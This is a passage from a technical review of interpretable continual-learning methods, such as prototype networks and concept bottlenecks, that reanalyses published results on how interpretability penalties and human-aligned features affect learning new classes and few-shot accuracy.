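In two prototype systems that keep training their backbones, the interpretability penalty seems to lower accuracy on the newest group of birds by about four percentage points, though a difference that small could be chance. In most tests, a concept bottleneck is about five points less accurate than a similar black-box network, whose inner features have no human labels, and much of that gap probably exists before training on the second group of classes begins. Nobody has designed an experiment to measure this loss, so both estimates come from results published for other purposes.

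### The newest and the oldest birds

A network isn't trained on anything after the last group, so its final accuracy on that group is also its accuracy when it first learned it. Rymarczyk and colleagues report final accuracy on each of four groups of fifty bird species, averaged over three runs. All the methods in this table use the same type of prototype network, and none keeps photographs from earlier groups.

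| Method | Newest group, task-aware | Oldest group, task-aware | Newest group, task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 75.9 | 0.7 | 75.9 |
| Learning without Memorizing | 77.2 | 19.5 | 77.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 74.3 | 16.9 | 53.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60.2 | 24.4 | 52.7 |
| ICICLE | 72.3 | 52.3 | 48.6 |
| Frozen backbone | 45.5 | 80.6 | 21.3 |

When the tester tells the network which group each bird belongs to, ICICLE scores 3.6 points below fine-tuning on the newest group. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the evidence that ICICLE loses any new learning is weak. Elastic weight consolidation scores 15.7 points below fine-tuning on the newest group, and still retains less than half as much of the oldest group as ICICLE does.

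On the newest bird classes, fine-tuning beats the frozen network by 30.4 points and ICICLE beats it by 26.8, so ICICLE keeps 88% of the benefit of training the backbone.

Retaining more than ICICLE does may mean losing much more new learning. Switching from fine-tuning to ICICLE gains 51.6 points on the oldest group and loses 3.6 on the newest. Switching from ICICLE to a frozen backbone gains another 28.3 points on the oldest group but loses 26.8 on the newest. Because these are three different methods rather than three settings of one penalty, nobody knows how steeply the loss rises between them.

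Yu and colleagues write that ICICLE substantially limits plasticity. The figures for the newest group give that claim little support, but they may understate the penalty's effect. ICICLE also starts its new prototypes near the old ones, which raises accuracy, while the fine-tuned network seems to start them at random. Rymarczyk and colleagues tested the penalty without this starting method, but they didn't report results for an otherwise identical network with λ = 0, which would isolate the penalty's effect.

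### Accuracy at first learning

For single runs of ICICLE, Rymarczyk and colleagues list the accuracy on each group right after the network learned it. With four groups, the task-aware figures are 80.6%, 75.9%, 75.9% and 69.8%. The penalty may make the network less able to learn new groups, but it probably explains only part of this decline. A network fine-tuned without the penalty would start from about the same 80.6%, because the penalty isn't applied to the first group, and it reached only 75.9% on the last group, possibly because those fifty species are harder to tell apart.

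In the run with ten groups of twenty species, first-learning accuracy didn't decline steadily either. It fell from 92.0% on the first group to between 74.7% and 78.4% on groups four to eight, then rose to 85.2% and 80.3% on the last two. If the growing number of old prototypes were making new species harder to learn, accuracy should have been lowest on the last groups.

Comparing ICICLE with a network trained on all the groups together suggests how much of ICICLE's total shortfall comes from new learning. The table splits that shortfall into two parts using the task-aware figures from the single runs.

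| | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 85.8 | 90.5 |
| ICICLE, average at first learning | 75.6 | 81.4 |
| ICICLE, final average | 66.3 | 56.7 |
| Shortfall at first learning | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Further loss by the end | 9.3 | 24.7 |

Splitting the birds into more groups made the later loss much larger, but the shortfall when each group was first learned stayed about the same. It is unclear how much of that shortfall the penalty caused, because the joint network also had all the photographs at once.

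### Why the task-agnostic gap is so much larger

When all 200 species are possible answers, ICICLE's accuracy on the newest group is 48.6%, compared with 75.9% for fine-tuning. This 27.3-point gap cannot all be attributed to interpretability regularisation, because the fine-tuned network has forgotten the old species and never predicts them, so it cannot mistake a new species for an old one.

ICICLE's correction for recency bias widens the gap further. Rymarczyk and colleagues set the constant for each earlier group so that the group outscores the newest one on 10% of the newest photographs, which misclassifies those photographs. With three earlier groups, the correction assigns between 10% and 30% of the newest photographs to old species, however well the network has learned the new ones.

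The 27.3 points can be divided into three parts using one run. ICICLE's task-aware accuracy on the newest group was 69.8%, 6.1 points below fine-tuning. Competition with old species lowered it by another 12.3 points, to 57.5%, and the constants lowered it by the remaining 8.9, to 48.6%. A different table, apparently for the same run, gives 50.5% instead of 57.5% as the accuracy before the constants were applied, which would attribute 19.3 points to competition and 1.9 to the constants.

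In both versions, less than a quarter of the gap comes from difficulty telling the new birds apart. Some of the gap caused by competition between new and old birds may also reflect a failure to learn, if the features don't separate a new sparrow species from an old one. The part caused by the constants can't reflect a failure to learn, because the constants don't change the features.

### CIP-Net with and without its stability term

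Di Valerio and colleagues come closer to a comparison with λ = 0. They trained CIP-Net on the same four-group task with and without the term that holds frequently used prototypes in place, but kept the network's other protections in both versions.

| CIP-Net | Newest, task-aware | Oldest, task-aware | Newest, task-agnostic | Oldest, task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the stability term | 82 | 83 | 70 | 25 |
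| Without it | 86 | 14 | 83 | 0 |

In the task-aware setting, accuracy with the regularisation term was 4 points lower on the newest birds and 69 points higher on the oldest than without it. In the task-agnostic setting, accuracy on the newest birds was 13 points lower with the term. As with ICICLE, much of that difference arises because the model trained without the term hardly ever predicts an old species.

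In the task-aware setting, both newest-group figures vary by about 6 points between runs. With that much variation, about 18 independent runs of each version would be needed for a 4-point difference to reach twice its standard error. The results table lists three runs, and the text mentions only one. Fewer runs would be enough if the researchers used the same random seeds and class splits for both versions and compared the results in pairs.

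In a preliminary test with ICICLE's ResNet-34 backbone, CIP-Net learned the newest group of birds about as well as ICICLE (71% against 72%) and remembered the oldest group better (74% against 52%). CIP-Net scored 82% on the newest group with a different backbone, so that gain over ICICLE can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### A concept bottleneck and its black-box counterpart

FeTrIL, a method by Petit and colleagues, is an unusually close black-box counterpart to CI-CBM. Both use the same frozen backbone and shifted features, an idea CI-CBM borrowed from FeTrIL, but FeTrIL has no layer of named concepts. The table shows how many points CI-CBM trails FeTrIL by in average incremental accuracy, calculated from the figures Javadi and colleagues list for backbones trained only on the first phase.

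| Dataset | 5 phases | 10 phases | 20 phases | One class per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 4.6 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

Part of the gap is a fixed loss of accuracy from the bottleneck. In the ten-phase runs, CI-CBM already had the lowest accuracy of the plotted methods in the first phase, which Javadi and colleagues attribute to the interpretability constraints. The penalty on changing old concepts can't be responsible, because there are none to protect at that point. The paper shows the first-phase accuracies only as curves, so the fixed loss can't be subtracted exactly.

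Tiny ImageNet allows a rough comparison. With ten phases, CI-CBM scores 48.3%, and the same bottleneck scores 50.4% when it keeps every old photograph. *FeTrIL++* (2024), an extension of FeTrIL, lists 52.5% for the original method and 55.2% as its upper bound. If that bound also represents training with all the old photographs, losing them lowers accuracy by 2.1 points for the bottleneck and 2.7 for the black box. The two upper figures differ by 4.8 points, the same as the gap between CI-CBM and FeTrIL in the table above. On this dataset, nearly all of that gap therefore seems to come from the bottleneck itself and would remain even with the old photographs. However, the two backbones were trained differently, so the exact match is partly luck.

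The gap between FeTrIL and CI-CBM doesn't widen from five to twenty phases, which suggests that the loss doesn't build up with every phase. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-Subset the gap almost closes, but a gap of 0.2 points doesn't fit a fixed loss of five points either. The twenty-phase runs on these two datasets start from 40 classes instead of 50, so both systems used a backbone trained on fewer classes. FeTrIL's accuracy was about four points lower than with ten phases, while CI-CBM's hardly changed. Javadi and colleagues took FeTrIL's scores from its own paper and trained their own backbone, so a better backbone might be making up for accuracy lost to the bottleneck. They could test this by putting an ordinary classifier on their own backbone.

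CI-CBM does lose more than FeTrIL in the runs that add one class at a time, which start from the same 40 classes. On ImageNet-Subset, going from twenty phases to sixty lowered CI-CBM by 6.1 points, FeTrIL by 1.7, and the bottleneck model that kept all old photographs by only 0.3. The extra loss therefore comes from missing data, not from the concepts themselves. When a phase adds a single class, every concept unit trains only on photographs of that class, and the stand-ins for all old classes copy that class's spread.

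Ji and colleagues provide further evidence that a better bottleneck method can recover some of the loss. With the same frozen features and concepts, their RetroCBM beat CI-CBM by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 21.6 points on aircraft. Both results used ten phases and were averaged over five class orders. Like CI-CBM, RetroCBM keeps no old photographs. Ji and colleagues don't include a black-box network for comparison, so we can't tell how much loss remains.

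Ji and colleagues also tested a penalty with a clear drawback. Suppose webbed feet are equally visible on ducks and geese, but the concept unit consistently gives ducks a lower score. The classifier can use that error to separate the two, which is a form of leakage. The penalty is the squared change in the gap between two similar classes' scores when the vision-language model's concept scores replace the predicted ones.

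On birds, raising this penalty's weight from 0 to 1 roughly halved how often two similar species swapped ranks after the replacement, but lowered average accuracy by about 12 points. A weight of 0.01 also reduced the swaps, with little change in accuracy. By contrast, CI-CBM's penalty only pushes old units to keep their pattern of scores, and its weight hardly affected accuracy. Penalties may reduce accuracy most when they remove information the classifier was using, whether or not that information matched a concept's name. Ji and colleagues report averages over all classes, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point drop came from old classes and how much from new ones.

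### Gaps to the best black-box methods

FeTrIL is the closest match to CI-CBM but not the most accurate black-box method, so the next table uses the highest black-box score that Javadi and colleagues list for each ten-phase setting. The last column gives the score of the bottleneck that keeps all old photographs.

| Backbone and dataset | Best black box | CI-CBM | Gap | Bottleneck with all old data |
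|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on first phase, CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-18 trained on first phase, Tiny ImageNet | 57.5 | 48.3 | 9.2 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-18 trained on first phase, ImageNet-Subset | 75.4 | 66.2 | 9.2 | 71.7 |
| DeiT trained on first phase, CIFAR-100 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 7.1 | 62.7 |
| DeiT trained on first phase, ImageNet-Subset | 75.5 | 54.6 | 20.9 | 58.9 |
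| Pretrained ViT, CIFAR-100 | 92.8 | 85.6 | 7.2 | 87.8 |
| Pretrained ViT, birds | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 88.7 |

In the three ResNet-18 rows, the best black-box method is EFC, which keeps training its backbone and restricts only some directions of change. It beats FeTrIL, which freezes its backbone, by 3.0 to 4.4 points, so much of CI-CBM's gap to EFC may come from freezing the backbone rather than from naming concepts. The two causes are linked in practice because CI-CBM needs a frozen backbone.

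APG scores highest in both rows for DeiT, a vision transformer. It trains extra layers that generate additional inputs for the transformer. Javadi and colleagues call CI-CBM's performance comparable to APG's, which is generous given that CI-CBM reaches 54.6% on ImageNet-Subset and APG reaches 75.5%. Even with every old photograph, the bottleneck trails by 16.6 points there, so forgetting explains only a small part of the difference. APG can adapt how the transformer processes a picture, while CI-CBM can only reweight features that were fixed after the first phase.

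With a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has thousands of categories, the gap on birds shrinks to 3.1 points. Interpretable models can even be more accurate when the backbone is strong enough. Yu and colleagues used the same CLIP image encoder for every method in their main comparison and report that their interpretable system beat the best competitor by up to 3.06 points in final accuracy on ImageNet-Subset. Their system also learned to match CLIP's scores for concepts written by ChatGPT, so the lead may come from this extra information rather than from the bottleneck.

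### How unconstrained are the black boxes?

A small gap between a regularised network and a black box shows that little new learning was lost, but only if the black box itself learned well. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, found that many black-box networks trained in stages learn hardly any new features. They trained networks on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five groups of 100, keeping 20 photographs from each old class. After each stage, they froze the backbone and trained a new classifier on the full ImageNet data, so the score depended on the quality of the features and not on a biased final layer.

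For five of the eight methods tested, this score stayed almost flat from the first stage to the last, so the features learned from 500 classes were about as useful for all 1,000 as the network's final features. In a reference network trained on all classes so far, the score rose almost linearly. Only one of the eight methods improved steadily. It adds a new feature extractor at every stage and freezes the earlier ones.

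FeTrIL goes further than those five methods by freezing its backbone entirely. *PASS++* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, a frozen backbone with a nearest-mean classifier kept good accuracy on classes it had already seen but did badly on each new group. The new classes overlapped with one another and with old classes in the representation.

*Rotation Augmented Distillation for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning with Detailed Analysis* (2023) reports the intransigence of black-box methods, meaning their shortfall on new classes, for a hard version of Tiny ImageNet. With ten steps, FeTrIL's intransigence was 30.4 points and its forgetting 13.4. PASS, which keeps training its backbone, had 32.0 and 20.2. Both methods fell far short on new classes without any interpretability constraint. The five points between CI-CBM and FeTrIL are therefore the loss from adding named concepts to a system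 that was already limited in what it could learn. The loss could be much larger compared with a network that is free to learn new features.

### What a direct test would need

The most basic measurement missing from these results is accuracy on new classes just after the network learns them. Researchers test after each phase, so they have this figure, but they rarely publish it. Rymarczyk and colleagues tried eleven weights for ICICLE's penalty and published only final averages. For C3L, the best accuracy reached at any point had to serve as a substitute. Javadi and colleagues report forgetting, but in the task-agnostic setting this measure combines lost knowledge with growing competition between classes. On CIFAR-100 with ten phases, CI-CBM's average forgetting was 13.0 points, and the bottleneck model that kept every old photograph still showed 8.7.

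Pretraining is a harder problem because ICICLE and CIP-Net both start from backbones trained on ImageNet, which already contains dozens of bird species. A network that learned features for crests and wing bars in pretraining doesn't need to build them again, so a penalty on changing its features would appear to hinder learning very little. ImageNet features don't cover everything, since the frozen network scored 45.5% on the newest birds, but nobody has checked which of the "new" concepts were new to the network.

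A direct test would start from one backbone trained only on pictures of the first group of classes. Researchers would then train identical copies of it in the same way, with the backbone free to move, and vary only the penalty's weight λ, from zero (the unpenalised twin) up to a value at which the old units hardly move. CI-CBM's sweep of β comes closest to this design, but its backbone is frozen.

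After each group, the researchers would record:

- task-aware and task-agnostic accuracy on the new group, before any correction of the scores
- the number of pictures the network needed to reach a set accuracy on that group
- concept fidelity for old and new units separately
- the accuracy of a fresh classifier trained on the frozen features, as in the test by Kim and Han

Measuring this loss would also require an ordinary network with the same backbone and no concept layer. Its accuracy lead over the zero-penalty copy on the first group is the fixed loss from the interpretable design. Any further fall in first-learning accuracy as the penalty weight rises is due to the penalty.

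Suppose the copy with zero penalty reaches a first-learning accuracy of 76% on the fourth group and 40% fidelity for old concepts, while a copy with a moderate penalty weight reaches 75% and 80%. The penalty would then preserve the old concepts with almost no loss of new learning. If first-learning accuracy fell to 60% instead, the penalty would be blocking features that the new classes need. The fresh classifier would show whether the representation lacked those features or the concept layer had failed to use them.

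## When do human-like features make new concepts easier to learn?

A constraint on a network's features might also let it learn new concepts from fewer examples, if the constraint matches how the world divides into concepts. Suppose a bird classifier has reliable units for "red crown" and "barred wing". To recognise a new woodpecker that has both, it only has to learn one combination, and a single photograph might be enough. A network whose features mix the crown with the bark behind it would need photographs against several backgrounds. Experiments support this idea best for broad categories. When classes differ in small details, pulling features towards human judgments often helps little and sometimes does harm.

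Few-shot learning tests the idea by giving the learner only a few labelled examples per class, such as one (one-shot) or five (five-shot). Researchers usually freeze the backbone and train a small classifier on its features, so accuracy depends on how well the existing representation suits the new classes.

### Measuring agreement with people

Most of these experiments use human judgments of similarity instead of named concepts. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. To get a network's choice, a program computes the similarity of each pair and picks the image that isn't in the most similar pair. If the similarity is 0.7 for a sparrow and a woodpecker, 0.2 for the sparrow and a lorry, and 0.1 for the woodpecker and the lorry, the lorry is the odd one out.

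The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Random guessing matches people's choices a third of the time. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, estimate that the best possible match rate is about 67%, because people disagree with one another. Two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs matched only about 35% of the choices.

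A good classifier can be bad at scoring similarity because its training only has to keep classes apart. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that nothing in this training directly encourages a network to place tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons.

A network can agree with people about similarity without having readable units, because rotating its features can change what each unit represents while leaving every similarity unchanged. Still, the two properties seem to be related. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that vision models tend to have more interpretable features when they agree with people's coarse similarity judgments. It concludes that organising features around broad human categories matters for interpretability, but matching human perception of fine visual detail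 does not.

### Can very unhuman features work too?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, analysed learning as communication between two people. Alice sees a new bird and Bob does not. Alice can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the gull than to the sparrow?", and Bob uses the answers to place the bird in his own representation. Let ε be the chance that a comparison comes out the opposite way in Bob's representation. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

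capacity = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The minimum number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/capacity. With ε = 0 the capacity is 1. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.53, so Bob needs nearly twice as many answers, and with ε = 0.3 he needs more than eight times as many. At ε = 0.5 he learns nothing from the answers. Above that the capacity rises again, reaching 0.53 at ε = 0.9, because Bob can reverse every answer if he knows most of them are flipped. Class labels can be converted into comparisons of this kind, so the theory predicts that learning speed follows a U-shape as alignment increases, with the slowest learning at medium alignment.

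Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 vision models align with people, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with 1 to 80 examples per class. The most aligned models learned best, and the least aligned generally did better than those in the middle. The pattern remained after they corrected for accuracy on ImageNet. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged.

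The low-alignment end of the U is hard to interpret. In the theory, learning is slowest when half of the comparisons are flipped, but the statistical test measured each model's distance from the average alignment of the 491 models, which may not match that point. One family of models, BEiT, had very low alignment but high few-shot accuracy. These models may have useful features in an unfamiliar arrangement, rather than human similarities in reverse.

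Highly aligned models could also be better at few-shot learning for other reasons. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that distillation and pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet were both associated with higher alignment and better few-shot learning. A more direct test is to make one model's features more human-like and compare its few-shot accuracy before and after.

### Broad categories from people, fine detail from pictures

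Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues did this with a linear map, W × features + b, fitted to the choices in THINGS. If people treated images a and b as the closest pair among a, b and c, the model's probability of agreeing is

p = exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc))

where s is the similarity of a pair after the map. The alignment loss is the average of −log p. For similarities of 2, 0 and 0, p is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24.

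The naive version adds only a penalty on large values in W. With one CLIP model, it raised agreement with people from 46.7% to 60.1%, but average five-shot accuracy dropped from 67.7% to 47.6%. THINGS consists mostly of comparisons between unrelated objects, so it contains plenty of information about how birds differ from lorries but hardly any about how two kinds of sparrow differ. A feature for a stripe above the eye barely helps predict people's choices, so the penalty shrinks its weights towards zero. After the naive map was applied, only 12.2% of ImageNet test images still had the same nearest neighbour.

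The better version, gLocal, minimises

(1 − α) × alignment loss + α × locality loss + λ × (distance from W to a scaled identity)²

A scaled identity multiplies every feature by the same number, so the last term favours leaving the representation as it was. The locality loss converts each image's similarities to all other images into probabilities, and penalises any change in these probabilities after the map is applied. The setting α controls the weight of this loss relative to human agreement. With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour.

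| CLIP model | Agreement: original | Agreement: naive | Agreement: gLocal | Five-shot: original | Five-shot: naive | Five-shot: gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 55.0 |
| ViT-L, WIT images | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B images | 47.5 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 71.1 | 50.7 | 72.3 |

In the middle row, the naive and gLocal versions agree with people equally often but differ by 22 points in five-shot accuracy. So we can't use odd-one-out agreement on unrelated objects to judge whether a representation is good for learning new classes. The results suggest using human judgments to arrange broad categories and taking the differences within each category from the pictures. No backbone had to learn a new feature in this experiment, so the results don't show that those fine differences can then stay frozen.

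The gains also depended on the type of class, and were largest for broad categories whose test images came from subclasses missing from the training examples. On one such dataset, Entity-13, accuracy with the WIT model rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100, it rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%. With the LAION-2B model, accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-100, from 79.0% to 78.5%, and on a set of textures, from 69.5% to 68.4%.

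For networks trained only to classify ImageNet, gLocal helped with broad categories and had almost no effect elsewhere. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects. If so, gLocal couldn't add them, because it is a linear map and can only rearrange the features a network already has.

A control experiment fitted the map to altered triplets in which the odd one out was never the object that people had chosen. This either left the representation unchanged or made downstream performance substantially worse. The improvement therefore seems to depend on people's actual judgments.

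### Retraining the backbone on human judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues went further and retrained whole backbones with a method called AlignNet. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work when it appeared in *Nature*. They first fitted a large teacher model to people's choices in THINGS, including how uncertain people were. The teacher then sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters, and a program drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Each student backbone learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs in each triplet. A penalty of λ times the squared distance between the student's current and original weights helped preserve fine detail.

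One student model had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. One-shot accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests across ten datasets, and on a dataset of pet breeds one model became 2.7 times as accurate. So training on human judgments about broad categories doesn't always harm a model's ability to make fine distinctions, at least when the loss also protects the old weights.

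Some of this improvement may come from copying a strong teacher. In one student, ViT-B, agreement on THINGS rose from 34.9% to 47.5% when it copied a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices, and to 60.5% when it copied the same teacher after fitting. About half of the gain in agreement therefore needed no human judgments.

Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of judgment in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations*. Their NIGHTS dataset contains about 20,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations that differ in properties such as pose, layout, colour or number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The loss is

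max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected image − distance to the chosen image))

If the distances are 0.32 and 0.30, the loss is 0.03. It reaches zero once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05.

This training reduced counting errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. It also helped find the same item of clothing in another photograph, raising the share of cases where CLIP's first result was correct from 4.6% to 8.6%. For few-shot classification, the researchers used the backbones to pick three labelled examples to show a vision-language model, which classified images from several fields more accurately when the backbone was human-aligned.

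Accuracy on ordinary image classification fell in 35 of 42 comparisons across six backbones and seven collections of everyday images, and on five of the collections it fell for every backbone. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that this is because images that look alike to people may belong to different categories. Two sparrows of different species in the same pose can look more alike than two photographs of one species, and the training loss pushes features to match how similar the images look to people.

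They also tried training on THINGS, which made counting and clothing retrieval worse. gLocal and AligNet did produce gains, but both methods included terms to preserve fine structure. The tasks also differed, since finding one particular garment depends on details that THINGS hardly covers. Training on NIGHTS quickly improved clothing retrieval, but performance declined after about 1,000 steps while remaining better than with the original backbone.

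Another option is to use human judgments only at the start. *Beginning with You* (2025) trains a vision encoder on the human judgments in NIGHTS, then trains it as usual on images and text. The later training can revise any wrong features the encoder learned from the judgments.

### Concepts that set the order of learning

Concepts can guide training without constraining any feature. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026) uses them to decide which new classes a network trains on most often at first. The paper's system, SACK, prompts a language model to list visible features of each class, such as "round ears" for a bear. An interpretability tool, CLIP-Dissect, then labels each unit in the network's last layer with the phrase that best matches its activity, and SACK keeps the best-matching quarter of these labels.

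For each new class, SACK compares every kept label with all the phrases for that class and records the closest match. The average of these matches is the class's weight, w. In pass g out of G through the new photographs, the chance of drawing a photograph from class y is

(1 − λ) × w(y) / (sum of all weights) + λ / (number of new classes), with λ = (g − 1)/(G − 1)

Suppose a network's kept labels are "webbed feet" and "long neck". A new goose class matches them at 0.9 and 0.7, which average to a weight of 0.8. A new hummingbird class matches them at 0.5 and 0.3, for a weight of 0.4. Geese make up two thirds of the photographs in the first pass, 58% halfway through training, and half in the last pass.

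Kundargi and colleagues added SACK to five existing methods on CIFAR-100, the 200 bird species and ImageNet-R, with ten groups of classes each. Final average accuracy rose in all thirty comparisons, by between 0.01 and 2.64 points. They conclude that SACK improves plasticity as well as stability. Their figures allow a check, because adding back the average loss on earlier groups gives the accuracy when the network first learned each group. These are the task-aware results on CIFAR-100:

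| Method | Final, without SACK | Final, with SACK | First learned, without SACK | First learned, with SACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 22.6 | 24.5 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| iCaRL (replay) | 82.9 | 83.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| DER (replay) | 80.3 | 83.0 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| DER++ (replay) | 80.5 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| CODA-Prompt (mostly frozen transformer) | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 |

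Only DER clearly learned new classes better with SACK. Across the fifteen task-aware comparisons, final accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average, but accuracy when classes were first learned rose by only 0.1 and fell in seven comparisons. SACK therefore seems to reduce forgetting more than it helps new learning. Starting with familiar classes may keep the old concepts in use while the network adjusts to the new group.

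Training order seems to matter. Kundargi and colleagues tried several schedules, including one that started with the least familiar classes, and got the best results by starting with the most familiar. With iCaRL, SACK also beat a schedule that favoured photographs the network was unsure about, by 50.5% to 49.4% in the task-agnostic setting. But every version had the same number of training passes, so the experiment can't show whether familiar concepts reduce the number of examples a network needs.

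### Reusing old prototypes for unlabelled birds

A harder test is to give the network no labels for the new classes. In *ProtoNCD*, Michalski, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2024) split the 200 bird species in half. Their network first learned 100 species from labelled photographs, using 101 shared prototypes. It then received unlabelled photographs of the other 100 species and 101 extra prototypes. A program sorted these photographs into provisional classes, which could use both old and new prototypes. For scoring, the program matched each provisional class to a real species, using the pairing that gave the highest accuracy.

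The reused prototypes make sense to a person. For example, the scarlet tanager, a new species, shared prototypes for black wings and a forked tail with the hooded oriole, which the network had already learned. The tanager also gained its own prototypes, including one for its red head and conical bill.

ProtoNCD was much less accurate than CRKD, the best black-box method. It scored 74.2% on known species and 44.7% on new ones, compared with 80.5% and 66.1% for CRKD. Michalski and colleagues attribute the loss to the emphasis on interpretability, especially for new classes. They don't state whether the other methods used the same backbone, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from interpretability.

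Their comparisons between versions of ProtoNCD are more informative:

| Old prototypes | How new prototypes start | Other change | Known species | New species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | noisy copies of old ones | none | 74.2 | 44.7 |
| Frozen | random | none | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| Frozen | exact copies of old ones | none | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Frozen | noisy copies of old ones | no distillation | 69.2 | 36.1 |
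| Free to move | noisy copies of old ones | none | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| Free to move | noisy copies of old ones | ICICLE's penalty added | 75.6 | 34.7 |

Freezing the old prototypes constrained the network but made new species easier to learn, raising accuracy on them by 7.0 points. Fixed prototypes may give the network steady reference points while it learns the new classes from provisional labels that are often wrong. Distillation from the saved first-stage network also raised accuracy on new species, by 8.6 points.

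ICICLE's penalty had the opposite effect. When the old prototypes were free to move, adding the penalty raised accuracy on known species by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy on new ones by 3.0. Freezing a prototype still allows its match with each patch of a new photograph to change, whereas ICICLE's penalty resists such changes. This is one of the few comparisons that isolate the penalty's effect on new classes, and it agrees with the small loss seen in the bird sequences. But Michalski and colleagues give only one figure per version, with no measure of spread, so a difference of three points could be due to chance.

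Starting new prototypes near old ones helped, as it did in ICICLE, but starting them as exact copies worked worse than starting them at random. Identical prototypes match the same parts at first, which may make it harder for them to specialise in different ones.

### A familiar combination and a missing detail

A small example shows when the hypothesis should hold. Suppose a representation has three numbers, for "red crown", "barred wing" and an unnamed eye stripe. Two previously learned species lie at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A new woodpecker has both named features, and its only labelled photograph gives (0.9, 0.8, 0). A second photograph of it gives (0.8, 0.9, 0.1), which is 0.17 from the first photograph and at least 0.81 from either learned species, so one labelled example is enough to recognise the woodpecker.

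With a fourth number that is 1 for bark in the background and 0 for sky, the two photographs are 1.01 apart if the labelled one shows bark and the second shows sky. The second photograph is then closer to an old species photographed against the sky, so the network misidentifies it. A constraint that reduces the influence of the background would restore the right answer without another example. AligNet made this kind of change to the lizards.

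The same constraint can be useless or harmful for learning two new sparrow species that differ only in the eye stripe. Both lie near (0, 0) on the named concepts. If the constraint removes the third number, as the naive map tends to, extra photographs can't separate the two species. If it keeps that number, one photograph of each, at (0, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, 0.9), is enough to tell them apart.

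Few-shot tests with frozen backbones can't measure how much a constraint impairs learning when the backbone has to build a new feature, because they only show how well a classifier uses existing features.

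## What happens when language models are tied to concepts?

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, so a list of a few hundred features can cover most of what it needs. A language model chooses among as many as 100,000 tokens, and the right choice can depend on grammar, spelling, tone or a name mentioned three pages earlier. No list of concepts covers all of that, so concept-constrained language models leave part of the representation unlabelled, like the free channels in image models. Each prediction then depends on both the named concepts and the unlabelled part, and it is hard to measure how much each contributes.

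### A concept layer beside an unlabelled one

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapts pretrained language models to classify and write text. For classification, a strict bottleneck is enough, and it is built much like the label-free one for images. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a smaller text model scores them instead of CLIP. On four text datasets, the resulting classifiers were one to five points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned models.

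Sun and colleagues closed the gap by setting a concept's score to zero whenever the concept came from another class's list. Accuracy came within 0.6 points of the ordinary model on two collections and slightly exceeded it on the other two. But this correction adds information about the class label to the concept scores. If a negative review praises the lobster and complains about the price, the target for "amazing flavors" becomes zero, even though the customer liked the food. The units therefore learn partly to predict the class, which is a form of leakage. Human raters gave the units 4.12 out of 5 for matching their names, but they saw only the texts that activated each unit most strongly, where such errors would rarely show.

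The model needs more than the concept layer to write text, so Sun and colleagues added an unlabelled layer beside it in Llama 3 8B. The named concepts were the labels of each text collection, such as four kinds of news. Both the concept layer and the unlabelled layer influence the choice of the next token, so the model could choose a token without relying on the concept units, as in image models.

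Adversarial training discourages this. A small linear classifier tries to read the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training pushes that layer towards values that leave the classifier equally unsure about every concept. The penalty on the layer is

Σ p × log p

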